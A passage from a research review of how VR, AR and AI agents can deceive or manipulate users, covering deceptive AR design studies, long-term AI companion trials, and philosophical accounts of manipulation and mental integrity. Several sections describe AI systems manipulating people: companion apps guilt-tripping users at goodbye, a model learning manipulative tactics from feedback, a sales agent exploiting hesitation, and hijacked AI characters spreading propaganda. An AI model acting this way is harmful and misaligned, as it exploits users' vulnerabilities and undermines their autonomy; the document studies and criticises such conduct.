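Rosenberg's example is a hiker whose walking stick sinks into mud. The hiker's hand feels only a change in pressure from the stick, but the hiker perceives soft ground one step ahead, rather than a soft stick, and adjusts the next step without thinking. This process sometimes goes wrong, and knowing the truth doesn't always correct it. Rosenberg often feels a parked car moving when large rollers pass it in a car wash.

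For a virtual object to become part of the perceived surroundings in this way, the evidence of the senses has to be consistent. Rosenberg lists four requirements:

- The virtual object has to stay in the right position relative to real ones.
- The user must be able to interact naturally with both kinds of object.
- Real and virtual objects must affect each other believably.
- Sight, sound, touch and the sense of one's own movement must match in time.

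In Rosenberg's research in the 1990s, a mismatch of just 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could be enough to spoil the effect.

If a user puts a virtual book on a real desk and it sinks into the wood, it stops seeming like part of the room. If the software stops the book at the surface but the user's hand keeps moving, the user sees one thing and feels another. Virtual shadows, matching light and a brief vibration on contact can all help. According to Rosenberg, a dim room seems as real as a bright one until someone's leg passes through the table, so the images don't have to be perfect.

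As with presence, though, perceiving an object as part of a room doesn't mean believing it is real. A cartoon dragon could sit on the desk and cast a perfect shadow without anyone mistaking it for an animal. To deceive people, an object also has to look real enough and be something they might expect to find there, such as a queue outside a restaurant. The walking stick and the car wash help explain how objects come to seem present, but they don't show how often people wearing today's headsets would mistake a virtual queue for a real one.

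AR may mislead people even without realistic objects. In a study by Rixen and colleagues, which Meinhardt and colleagues summarise, participants tended to trust what an AR device displayed about a person over what that person told them.

### An advert that only one person sees

Virtual product placement inserts a sponsor's product or promotional event into a user's surroundings as if it belonged there. In Rosenberg's example, a sports fan sees a passer-by wearing the jersey of the fan's favourite team. The jersey advertises a sports bar a few blocks ahead. Software has added it for this fan, and other people on the street may see a different advert or none.

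Showing people different scenes removes an ordinary check on deception. Two friends in a real shop can look at the same shelf and argue about it. In a virtual shop, if only one of them sees a crowd around a product, the other can't point out that the crowd looks fake. Journalists and regulators would have the same problem, because visiting the shop themselves would not show them what another user saw.

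There is little evidence on how well such placements would work. Advertisers often want people to remember a brand, but presence may not help with that. *AdVRtize* (2021), a project page from the University of Würzburg, cites a VR game in which players who felt more present remembered fictional brands less well, and a study in which people recalled fewer brands after a 3D film than after a 2D one. Other work it mentions found that immersion improved memory for where objects were and which tasks people had completed. People also remembered placements better when they could interact with them. These findings are about memory, so they don't show whether seeing a jersey would lead a fan to go to the bar.

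### A lamp post in front of the question

In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested deceptive designs by simulating AR inside a VR headset, partly because testing them on real streets could be dangerous. Their 15 participants raced through a virtual maze of streets and answered six yes-or-no questions along the way, such as whether they would share their phone number, student ID or grades. Bright light or a lamp post obscured the key words, so reading the whole question took extra time.

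Participants answered yes 71.1% of the time, although they had rated privacy as very important to them. Nobody answered the same questions with a clear view, so the experiment cannot show whether the obstructions increased that figure. Meinhardt and colleagues go beyond what they tested in saying it showed that more people agreed when the obstructions were present. People who said yes more often also finished the maze faster. They may have skipped the hidden words, or people in a hurry may just press yes.

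A second part of the experiment used vibrations in the hand-held controllers. Participants found significantly more notices when the vibration came from the same side as the notice than when it came from the opposite side. Vibrations chosen to feel happy or sad made no significant difference (p = 0.558). Without a no-vibration version for comparison, the experiment can't show whether vibrations on the same side helped participants, vibrations on the opposite side distracted them, or both.

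### A walk through Augsburg

Meinhardt and colleagues asked more people about more kinds of deceptive design, but they measured opinions instead of choices. Their 74 participants, all US residents, watched 13 two-minute videos on an ordinary monitor. Each video simulated the view through mixed-reality glasses on a walk through Augsburg, Germany. One contained only useful additions, such as directions and the weather. Each of the other 12 also applied one of four deceptive techniques to a restaurant, a pedestrian's shoes or a person.

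| Technique | Restaurant | Shoes | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | Virtual food and the question "Are you hungry?" | A message that the shoes would suit the viewer | Hearts and the words "She likes you" |
| Forced registration | A wall blocks the view and demands payment for a table | A subscription notice covers the shoes | A lock covers the face until the viewer upgrades |
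| Hiding information | The system books a table without asking | The system adds the shoes to a shopping cart | The system writes a message that it may send automatically |
| Urgency | A countdown for the last table | A countdown for a 50% discount | A countdown surrounded by hearts |

All 12 deceptive versions made participants less comfortable and less willing to use the glasses than the plain version did. Participants also found these versions more manipulative and more threatening to their freedom. On a seven-point scale, their average intention to use the glasses was 4.67 for the plain version, 3.64 for emotional manipulation and 3.14 for forced registration. Participants reacted especially badly to the covered face and to the shoes in the shopping cart.

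"She likes you" provoked relatively little resistance. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that people found it flattering, which could make this kind of manipulation more dangerous. Emotional manipulation and hiding information affected comfort and resistance similarly across the three targets, so the researchers argue that classifications of deceptive design should consider its effects as well as its methods.

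The experiment can't show whether any of the techniques worked, because nobody could book a table or buy the shoes. Participants' dislike of a technique doesn't mean it failed, since somebody who dislikes a countdown may still hurry to beat it. The techniques were also easy to see. If the glasses had quietly removed a rival restaurant, participants would not have known to complain.

### Ordinary tricks in real VR apps

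VR products already on sale use much simpler methods. In *Immersive Invaders*, Hadan, Valiquette and colleagues (2025) examined how 12 top-rated VR games and apps handle privacy. *Studying Immersive Deception*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that deceptive design in commercial VR relied heavily on flat dialogue windows and checkboxes, much like those on websites. The apps studied did not manipulate perception or emotion in the ways other researchers had imagined. Features such as realistic simulation strengthened the deception but did not create it.

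People may respond differently to an ordinary checkbox when they are wearing a headset. In *Rushed by Discomfort, Trapped by Immersion*, Hadan, Valiquette and colleagues (2026) surveyed 481 users about deceptive privacy designs in eight scenarios from commercial VR. They found that such designs can exploit physical strain as well as weaknesses in judgement, and call this "Ergonomic Susceptibility". For example, someone with a sore neck might accept a long privacy notice to take the headset off sooner.

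The wish to stay immersed can also lead people to give up privacy. In the survey, users were more likely to accept invasive data collection when the app presented it as a way to preserve the experience. They often recognised the manipulation, but some had become resigned to losing their privacy after years of similar treatment outside VR. The survey can't measure how much discomfort or immersion changes what people agree to while wearing a headset. An experiment could show the same notice after five minutes and after an hour, and compare how many people accept.

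Many users also don't know what they are agreeing to. *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024) reports a survey of 464 XR users. They had limited awareness of what the sensors can reveal, such as involuntary signs of emotion, and this narrowed the ways they protected themselves.

### Suspicious emails in a headset

A headset can make people less safe even if nobody designed it to deceive them. In *User Experiences with Suspicious Emails in Virtual Reality Headsets*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 students, 20 using an Apple Vision Pro and 20 using a Meta Quest 3. The students opened their own Gmail accounts and judged messages in their spam folders. The day before, the researchers had secretly sent each student a harmless email that Gmail was likely to flag as suspicious. Half of these emails had a link and half had a blank Word document attached. The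 researchers asked the students to say what they would do with suspicious emails, without clicking links or downloading attachments.

Two Vision Pro users clicked the link anyway, and one Quest user opened the attachment. The paper attributes all three mistakes to the headsets' controls. The Quest user immediately reacted as if it were an accident. The two Vision Pro users said only briefly that they had not meant to click, then agreed when the researchers suggested that the headset was too sensitive. Five Vision Pro users complained that clicking was too easy, and four Quest users couldn't point precisely enough to inspect a link or attachment.

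The experiment had no comparison group using phones or laptops, and Sharevski and colleagues say they did not aim to measure how often phishing succeeds. Since the students were not supposed to click, the test also reveals more about slips than about misplaced trust.

Warnings seemed to help. About 75% of the students who saw one said they would not interact with the email, compared with 20% of those who saw none. But Gmail decided which emails got a warning, so the emails with warnings may have differed from those without. Ten students reported no warning, but the researchers couldn't see the students' view, so they could not always tell whether Gmail had shown none or the student had missed it. The researchers also suggest that an attacker could cover just the warning banner, but they did not test this.

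### Discovering false evidence

Altered surroundings can also change what people believe. For a Stanford University class, students built a virtual moonscape and invited their teachers to visit. The teachers walked up to the lunar lander, touched it and felt awe. Then a sound made them turn around, and they saw a warehouse with film cameras, lights and snacks for the crew, as if Hollywood had faked the 1969 moon landing.

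Brown, Bailenson and Hancock, who were involved in the course, describe the visit in *Misinformation in Virtual Reality* (2023). They call such an encounter a "mis-experience" and a false belief that may result from it a "misperception". The distinction matters here because the teachers had the mis-experience, but none of them came to believe that the landing was fake.

A VR scene lets visitors look around and find false evidence themselves, whereas a false article makes a claim and a false video shows an event from angles its maker chose. In Brown and colleagues' main example, a visitor to a virtual polling station looks behind a ballot box and discovers hidden ballots, or walks closer to two officials and hears them whispering. The researchers think this active discovery would make false information more persuasive. Other characters could add social pressure, and the scene could change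 between visits as if events had continued while the visitor was away.

Not every feature of VR would help. Seeing in depth matters mainly for objects within about six metres, so it would add little to a panorama of a flat Earth. A wide field of view would suit the panorama but might distract visitors from the ballots in the polling station.

When they wrote their paper, Brown and colleagues knew of no research that had deliberately tested misinformation in VR. They expect such misinformation to be powerful because visiting a virtual scene feels like first-hand experience. But hidden ballots in a virtual room are evidence only of what the designer put there, and most visitors would presumably realise this. People who already want to believe the story may be more easily convinced. AR could reduce scepticism, since a virtual ballot would appear in a real polling station instead of an obviously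 artificial room.

### Scenes made at the moment of choice

So far, the work needed to build virtual places has limited this kind of deception. Brown and colleagues note that a good VR scene can take thousands of hours to make, because visitors can look at it from any position. Someone in a virtual pizza parlour might crawl under a table, so the designer has to build the underside too. Generative AI can reduce that work by producing objects, dialogue and eventually whole scenes from short instructions. AR needs even less work, because the street already exists and the system only has to add a jersey or a queue.

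AI also lets the system decide what to add while the device is in use. Language models that take in live video and sound can recognise what a wearer is looking at and who is nearby. If the wearer hesitated between two restaurants, the system could add a queue of people of about the wearer's age outside one of them. A conventional advertiser would have to prepare that scene in advance, without knowing where the wearer would stop. If the system also used the feedback loop described earlier, it could change the queue when the wearer looked away.

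Headsets with cameras and AI assistants are already on sale, and software can generate images and 3D objects. A convincing queue is harder to produce because the simulated people, like Rosenberg's coffeehouse couple, have to blend in with real ones. The effect on the customer is the least certain part of this scenario. Tailoring added little in most of the text experiments, and a queue of strangers of any age might work just as well as a tailored one.

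## Influence that builds up over long or repeated use

An AI companion that someone talks to every evening has months to influence them and can try again after a failure, whereas a fake queue outside a restaurant has only seconds to influence a passer-by. Over those months, the user might grow attached to the companion, the companion might learn which approaches work on them, and they might stop asking other people for advice. Each of these could happen without the others. For example, someone can become attached to an agent that learns nothing.

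Most of the experiments described so far lasted less than an hour, apart from a few follow-ups such as the one with the talking whale. In the longer studies, people either used VR for hours or weeks without an AI agent, or talked to an AI by text or voice for weeks without a headset.

### A working week in a headset

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022), 16 university staff did their own jobs in a Quest 2 headset for five eight-hour days and at an ordinary desk for another five. Two more people dropped out on their first day in VR, one with a migraine after four hours and the other feeling anxious, sick and disoriented after about two.

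Those who finished scored 34.3 in VR and 9.2 at the desk on a questionnaire about symptoms such as nausea, dizziness and eye strain. The VR score falls into the questionnaire's worst category. One participant described "45 minutes of high performance and then 3 hours of headache". Participants' eyes felt less tired as the week went on, and five said they had got used to the headset. Still, only three of the 16 preferred VR to the desk.

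Earlier studies of a single day in VR found milder symptoms. *Extended Reality for Knowledge Work in Everyday Environments* (2021) suggests that this was because office work uses fairly static images, and attributes much of the remaining discomfort to the headsets' weight and shape. But the people who worked in VR for a week were also doing office work, so static images don't guarantee comfort.

Lighter devices may not solve the problem either. *Working in Extended Reality in the Wild* (2024) compared a laptop, AR glasses and a VR headset in real-world settings. Average sickness scores were 22.6 for the laptop, 45.7 for the glasses and 56.5 for the headset. The glasses were relatively light, but some people complained of eye strain and pressure on the head. Users may spend much less time with an agent that depends on such devices than with one on a phone.

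### Whether presence lasts

Presence could grow as people learn to use the equipment, or fade as the novelty wears off. Han, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *People, places, and time*, found both patterns in two university courses whose students met in VR once a week for eight weeks. The first study analysed 81 students and the second 137.

| Average change per week | First course, 7-point scale | Second course, 5-point scale |
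|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the avatar is one's own body | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Social presence | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Feeling of being in the place | +0.08 | −0.05 |

All six changes were statistically significant. From the first session to the last, the feeling of being in the place rose by about 0.6 points in the first course and fell by about 0.3 in the second. The first course used the same virtual workshop every week, while the second moved to a new place each time and had smaller groups. Either difference might explain the opposite results, but the studies weren't designed to test this.

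*Usage Matters* (Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci, 2026) surveyed 295 users of social VR platforms such as VRChat. People who used VR more often and for longer at a time reported more presence, but the number of years they had used it made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that developers could increase presence by encouraging regular visits, for example with daily login rewards. The survey doesn't establish that more regular use would increase presence, because people who feel strongly present may choose to use VR more.

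Discomfort may also limit presence over a long session. In *Presence and Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Are Negatively Related*, Weech, Kenny and Barnett-Cowan (2019) concluded that people who feel sicker in VR tend to feel less present, although they found few large studies. Biener and colleagues measured only moderate presence during the working week, averaging 3.06 out of 6.

Presence therefore does not consistently rise or fade with use. Even a steady rise might add little to an agent's influence, because presence seems to affect persuasion only weakly.

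### Liking an agent less and missing it more

AI companions are available at any hour, cost little and never seem annoyed or judgemental. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) gives these as reasons people come to rely on them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial described here. The researchers had 2,028 British adults chat with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. They made five versions of the model by adjusting its internal activity. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and behaved like a friend.

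In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The difference in attachment lasted. People felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this difference grew slightly over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so the approaching end of the trial may have caused it.

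Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. They found that pattern in 23% of participants. But they sorted everyone into one of four patterns by whether wanting and liking each rose or fell, so the 23% may include people whose feelings barely changed. The comparison between versions is more informative, with about one more person showing the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

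The moderately warm version increased attachment the most, and the warmest put some people off. Neither warmth nor the month of conversation detectably improved loneliness or other aspects of social health.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found less sign of a lasting habit. They assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, an AI companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, but only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. However, people who seek out an AI companion may become more attached than people paid to use one.

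Companies can also exploit attachment when a user tries to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation. The tactics, which significantly increased engagement, included making users feel guilty, suggesting they would miss out on something and describing the companion as physically holding them back.

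None of this shows that attached users are easier to persuade, though Kirk and colleagues found that reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions. *Virtual Humans in Virtual Reality Mental Health Research* (Wei, Freeman and Rovira, 2025) describes a study of headset therapy for 70 people with a fear of spiders, in which a stronger bond with the virtual therapist predicted a better result. The bond may have helped the treatment work, but patients who were improving may also have warmed to the therapist.

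### How quickly an agent could learn what works

Suppose a virtual fitness coach has two ways of persuading a user to exercise today. One works on this user 30% of the time and the other 10%, but the coach starts with no data on which works better. If it tries each 12 times and keeps the one that worked more often, it will pick the better one about 90% of the time. At one attempt a day, this would take 24 days. A virtual car dealer that meets the same customer every few years could not learn this way and would have to rely on what worked on other people.

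If the success rates were 22% and 18%, the coach would need about 330 attempts with each approach to be equally reliable. That would take nearly two years, and the user's preferences might change in the meantime. This second case may be more realistic, since tailoring arguments to individuals usually produced small gains in the text experiments.

The user would also be learning, and after two dozen attempts the coach's usual appeals might sound stale or calculated. In the quiz experiment, people became harder for Claude to mislead as the questions went on.

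An agent also needs a memory to learn about one person, but memory alone may have little effect. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could use their previous chats. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without access. They didn't find it more engaging or likeable, though they saw it as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. Warm versions without access to past chats also seemed more personalised than cold ones, so a friendly manner can partly create the impression of being remembered.

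The trial tested whether memory makes a chatbot more appealing. It did not test a chatbot that records which arguments succeed and uses that record to choose the next one. The study with simulated users, described earlier, showed that a model can learn manipulative tactics from feedback, but it did not follow real people over time.

### Whether other advisers lose influence

An AI companion could gain influence just because its user talks less to other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. At the end, participants who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who used it less, after the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

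The effects were small, and the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so someone who had a bad month might both see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more. Participants overall also socialised slightly less by the end of the study, but it had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could be responsible. Guingrich and Graziano included such a group, which played word games instead, and found no significant effect on relationships. In the first two weeks, their Replika users even reported wanting company more than the word-game players did.

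Seeing friends less is also only a rough sign that their advice matters less. A person might see friends as often as before but ask only the AI about money. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 to 10 points over the month. The trial's measure of reliance doesn't show whether the model replaced another adviser or advised people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

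A VR headset can cut people off more directly, at least while they wear it. Nine of the 16 people who worked in VR for a week liked the isolation because it helped them concentrate. Three found it a little frightening that they couldn't see who else was in the room. Someone wearing a headset can't easily exchange a sceptical look with a friend while a virtual adviser is talking.

### Delusional beliefs and other rare harms

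Average effects measured in a few thousand people reveal little about rare crises. Suppose long conversations with an AI led one user in 10,000 to develop a delusional belief. A trial with 2,000 people would probably include no such cases, while a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such cases. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that reports of mental health crises, and lawsuits over the deaths of young users, point to risks for vulnerable people that a trial of the general population can miss.

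Their trial did find that, after a month of use, belief that AI is really conscious was about 5 points higher among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one, although most still rejected the idea. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Repeated contact can therefore shift a belief, but thinking that an AI might be conscious is not in itself a delusion.

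In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems who reported psychological harm from using a conversational AI. Nearly 97% of the incidents involved text. About half interfered with daily life, and 7.6% had effects that lasted a year or more. The survey can't show how common such harm is, because the researchers recruited people who had experienced it.

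### Why the effects could differ in VR

A companion in a headset could create stronger attachment than a chatbot because it can sit beside the user, make eye contact and react to the user's movements. It could also make leaving harder by looking hurt or standing in front of the door, whereas a text companion describes holding on to the user. The user could still take the headset off.

Yet a more human way of communicating doesn't always increase dependence. In Fang and colleagues' study, people who talked to ChatGPT aloud were less dependent on it than people who typed for the same amount of time, though this advantage shrank with heavier use. People also spent longer with the voice versions, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. A virtual body might likewise make each minute less habit-forming but lead people to stay longer. It could also make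 an already warm character seem too warm, as the warmest chatbot did.

The clearest reason to expect weaker effects in VR is that people use it much less often. The chatbot trials relied on daily or near-daily contact. Among the social VR users Chen and colleagues surveyed, 1% used VR every day and 78% used it a few times a month at most. Their sessions most often lasted 30 to 60 minutes. At one session a week, the fitness coach would need almost six months to make the 24 attempts that a daily coach could make in less than a month.

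Smart glasses could give an agent daily contact with users who wore them all day, but many have no display, so the agent could only be a voice. An operator could also run the same companion on several devices, so that it messaged the user's phone during the week, appeared in a headset at the weekend, and remembered both. None of these trials used a headset or glasses to test an agent that remembers its user, so they can't show whether occasional visits in VR would strengthen a relationship formed mostly through text.

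## Threats to psychological security and autonomy

An AI companion can change a lonely user's behaviour by persuading them to go for an evening walk or to take out a loan. Experiments can measure both changes but cannot determine which is harmful. Some writers judge harm by the effect on the mental stability of whole populations, and others by whether a person's decisions are still their own.

### Psychological security, of nations and of people

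Pashentsev and Sebekin (2023), in *Metaverses, Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to Psychological Security*, take the first approach. Evgeny Pashentsev works at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry, and Sergey Sebekin at Irkutsk State University. They define a metaverse as a global, permanent virtual space that people enter as avatars. They expect hostile states, companies and criminals to use AI there in several ways.

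An attacker could copy a politician's face, voice and manner to stage a scandal, or invent a leader for a sect or a virtual state. Hackers could take over a helpful AI character or retrain it to spread propaganda. Profiling software could work out what frightens a user and make their virtual surroundings look sinister. A simulated dead relative could urge a grieving person to do something. Algorithms could surround each social group with content that confirms its beliefs, which would divide society further.

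All of these are scenarios, and Pashentsev and Sebekin report no experiments or incidents from virtual worlds. Their real examples of software going badly wrong come from outside virtual worlds, such as a Microsoft chatbot that began posting hateful messages within a day in 2016 and a British exam-grading algorithm that led to street protests in 2020. These examples don't show that propaganda works better in a headset.

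Some of the scenarios are also more plausible than others. Hijacking a character built on a language model might only require changing its written instructions. Polarising a country through a metaverse would take millions of regular users, and Meta has been moving its own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, to phones. Pashentsev and Sebekin assume that nobody will control the metaverse, but Meta runs Horizon Worlds.

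The term "psychological security" has more than one meaning. *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), a Moscow report from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, starts from psychologist Abraham Maslow's account of the individual need for security, which includes stability and confidence about the future. It then defines national psychological security as the protection of citizens, social groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences. Pashentsev, who coordinated the report, builds on both definitions to describe international psychological security, which protects relations between states from such influences.

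The individual and national senses of psychological security can conflict. A soothing companion may make a user feel secure while steering them into a bad loan, and accurate news about a failing bank may make people anxious while helping them protect their savings. Somebody also has to decide which influences are "negative". The Moscow report counts artificially inflated fears of AI as a threat to psychological security, including horror stories about robots taking everyone's jobs. A government that applied this idea broadly could treat critics of AI as a security problem. Theories of manipulation and autonomy avoid some of these problems because they concern how an influence affects a person's judgement, not whether it disturbs public calm.

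### An insurance agent that notices hesitation

In a hypothetical sale, a customer wearing a headset discusses life insurance with an embodied agent. When the agent states the monthly price, the customer pauses and looks away. The software classifies this as hesitation, so the agent stops discussing the price and asks who would support the customer's children. Everything the agent says is true, but the customer buys the policy without knowing that the software is monitoring their reactions, and pays more than they need to.

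Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would probably call this manipulation, which they define as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it. The customer hears the question about children but has no way of knowing why it came at that moment.

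Some manipulation seems completely open, which is a problem for this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The teenager isn't trying to hide anything, although Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden influence.

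Another definition, that manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, doesn't fit the insurance case, because the customer hears a question, thinks about it and makes a decision. It would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as people imagine, but it almost certainly doesn't. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include the insurance agent, but also anyone who dresses up for a job interview.

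Many philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes a person's reasoning worse. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. By this test, the insurance agent is manipulative because it draws attention away from the price, which is the problem with the policy.

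A further test is whether the influence exploits a vulnerability. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with AI, treats this as separate from hidden intent. The distinction is useful here because a customer who hesitates may be responding sensibly to a high price rather than showing a weakness. The agent could respond to the hesitation by offering a cheaper policy. It exploits the customer only if it instead plays on a fear that crowds out other thoughts.

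The last test concerns autonomy. Susser and colleagues describe autonomous people as able to think through their choices and, on reflection, endorse their reasons as their own. People needn't reflect on every choice, so the test is whether they would endorse their reasons if they did. A customer who later saw a log of the sale might welcome the reminder about the children or reject the whole approach.

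The table applies these tests to the original sale and then changes one detail at a time.

| Test | Original sale | Customer fully understands the sensing | Agent's claims are false | Policy is good for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative, but perhaps justified |
| Does it make reasoning worse? | Manipulative | Manipulative if it still distracts from the price | Manipulative | Depends on why the customer buys |
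| Does it exploit a weakness? | Manipulative if it plays on fear | Same as the original | Manipulative if the lies play on fear | Same as the original |
| Would the customer endorse it on reflection? | Probably not | More likely | Almost certainly not | Possibly |

### What disclosure, truth and benefit change

The verdicts in the second column require real understanding, which a privacy notice rarely provides. Susser and colleagues say that a person would need to know who is influencing them, how and why. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI, argues that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, because warmth and gentle repetition can make a suggested choice feel like the user's own. Even understanding may not be enough, since telling people about the sensing in the heart-rate chatbot experiment did not clearly reduce how far their opinions moved. If larger experiments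 confirm this, an influence could remain effective even after it is disclosed.

Being truthful doesn't guarantee that influence is acceptable either. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. One could defend such framing by saying that the surgeon has to describe the risk somehow, just as the insurance agent has to choose its next topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival job candidate out of the door.

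The hardest detail to judge is whether the customer benefits. Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it damages the process of deciding. They compare it to a lifelong bad habit vanishing overnight, which would please the person but also leave them confused and suspicious about the cause. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm. The encyclopedia describes a friend who manipulates a woman into not returning to an abusive partner she has already decided to leave. The friend interferes with her decision in the moment but supports the one she made for herself.

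Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that manipulation does not always reduce autonomy. They imagine Cordula, whose app reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question social conventions. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and endorses every change. Klenk and Hancock think the app manipulates her even though she meets the usual conditions for autonomy. Others might deny that this is manipulation, or doubt that her endorsement shows autonomy, because the app helped to produce it.

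Their practical conclusion holds whichever reply one accepts. Whether a technology reduces people's autonomy is partly an empirical question, and most persuasion experiments measure only whether people changed their minds. The e-book experiment could have gone further by showing buyers how the chatbot had promoted sponsored titles and letting them swap their choice. The proportion who swapped would be only a rough measure of how many rejected the influence on reflection, because people often defend a choice once they have made it.

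An AI agent rewarded for sales might learn by trial and error to mention children when customers hesitate, without anyone having planned it. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intention, so it fits this case poorly. The encyclopedia describes an alternative from Michael Klenk, who argues that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals good reasons. Under this account, a company that rewards sales and never checks how its agent makes them would be responsible for manipulation through negligence. That seems a better rule for such systems, since otherwise a company could avoid blame by not checking its agent's methods.

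None of these accounts is generally accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### What two philosophers warned about in 2016

In *Real Virtuality*, Madary and Metzinger (2016) proposed a code of ethics for VR shortly before the first consumer headsets of the current generation went on sale. Both were philosophers at the University of Mainz who had worked on a European project about virtual bodies.

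Madary and Metzinger's argument starts from evidence that surroundings affect behaviour without people noticing. In one experiment, coffee drinkers at a university put about three times as much money in a collection box when a picture of eyes hung above it. The creator of a virtual world controls everything around the user and can change it quickly, so Madary and Metzinger concluded that VR offers new and especially powerful means of manipulation. Extending the evidence to VR is reasonable as a warning, but the coffee experiment didn't use VR, and later VR experiments have found effects of very different sizes.

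Madary and Metzinger also warned about a false sense of agency, the feeling of having done something that someone else did. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, people heard a word through headphones just before a cursor stopped on a matching picture. They felt that they had moved the cursor, although another person had. A virtual shop could try to create a similar feeling by moving a customer's virtual hand towards a product. Madary and Metzinger call this a clear violation of autonomy. They don't condemn every case, but consider it unacceptable when the motive is greed. A related worry is the "social hallucination", in which a user has a strong sense of dealing with another person when only software is there.

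Madary and Metzinger suggested, explicitly as speculation, that heavy use of virtual reality might make the real world, or a person's own body, feel unreal, and they asked for long-term studies. They also cited a 1993 case in which a player of a text-only online game took control of other players' characters and forced those characters into sexual acts. At least one victim reported psychological trauma. Madary and Metzinger expected full immersion to make such experiences far worse. The case is a reason to take virtual abuse seriously, but it also shows that such abuse can cause serious harm without a headset.

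Despite these fears, they opposed general limits on how much time adults may spend in VR. They wanted people to be as free as possible to choose their own states of mind, and argued for a constitutional right to "mental self-determination".

### A right to one's own mind

Other writers call this freedom cognitive liberty. The related but narrower right to mental integrity protects a mind from interference by others. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) starts from the right to bodily integrity, which forbids significant interference with someone's body without consent and is already recognised in many states. If a stranger may not inject a person with a drug that makes them compliant, it seems odd to let the stranger produce the same compliance by other means.

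The comparison needs a limit, because every conversation changes somebody's mind a little. In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas (2026) argues that the right covers actions that significantly alter a person's mental state through processes that don't respond to reasons. Even an unwelcome argument doesn't infringe it. Douglas thinks that subliminal images can infringe it, as can the conditioning produced by loot boxes (boxes of random prizes in video games).

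By this standard, the insurance agent's question about children is probably acceptable, since children are a reason to buy life insurance. Secretly making the customer's avatar shorter would be harder for a platform to justify. Being shorter is no reason to accept a bad offer, yet in the bargaining experiment short avatars seemed to make people more likely to accept one. It is less clear whether such a change is "significant", particularly if it alters only a few decisions in a hundred.

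A violation might also occur before the agent says anything. Shiner and O'Callaghan (2026), in *Privacy 6.0*, suggest that people are beginning to think of privacy as mental integrity. If so, reading the customer's hesitation could already be an intrusion.

The rights to mental integrity and cognitive liberty can conflict. A rule that stopped every agent from adapting to a user's emotions would protect mental integrity but reduce the cognitive liberty of users who wanted an agent to notice when they were losing heart and encourage them.

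### Salespeople and advertisers already do this

A good human salesperson also notices hesitation and changes the pitch. Advertisers have long sold products by appealing to fear and vanity, and philosophers disagree about how much harm this does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people. Michael Phillips concluded in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that some advertising does manipulate people but that critics greatly overestimate its power.

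This objection is right about adaptation. Nobody complains when a salesperson sees a puzzled look and explains the price again, and nobody should complain when software does the same. But a practice can be old and still be harmful. A salesman who used a widow's grief to sell her an overpriced policy would be manipulating her, just as software would be if it did the same.

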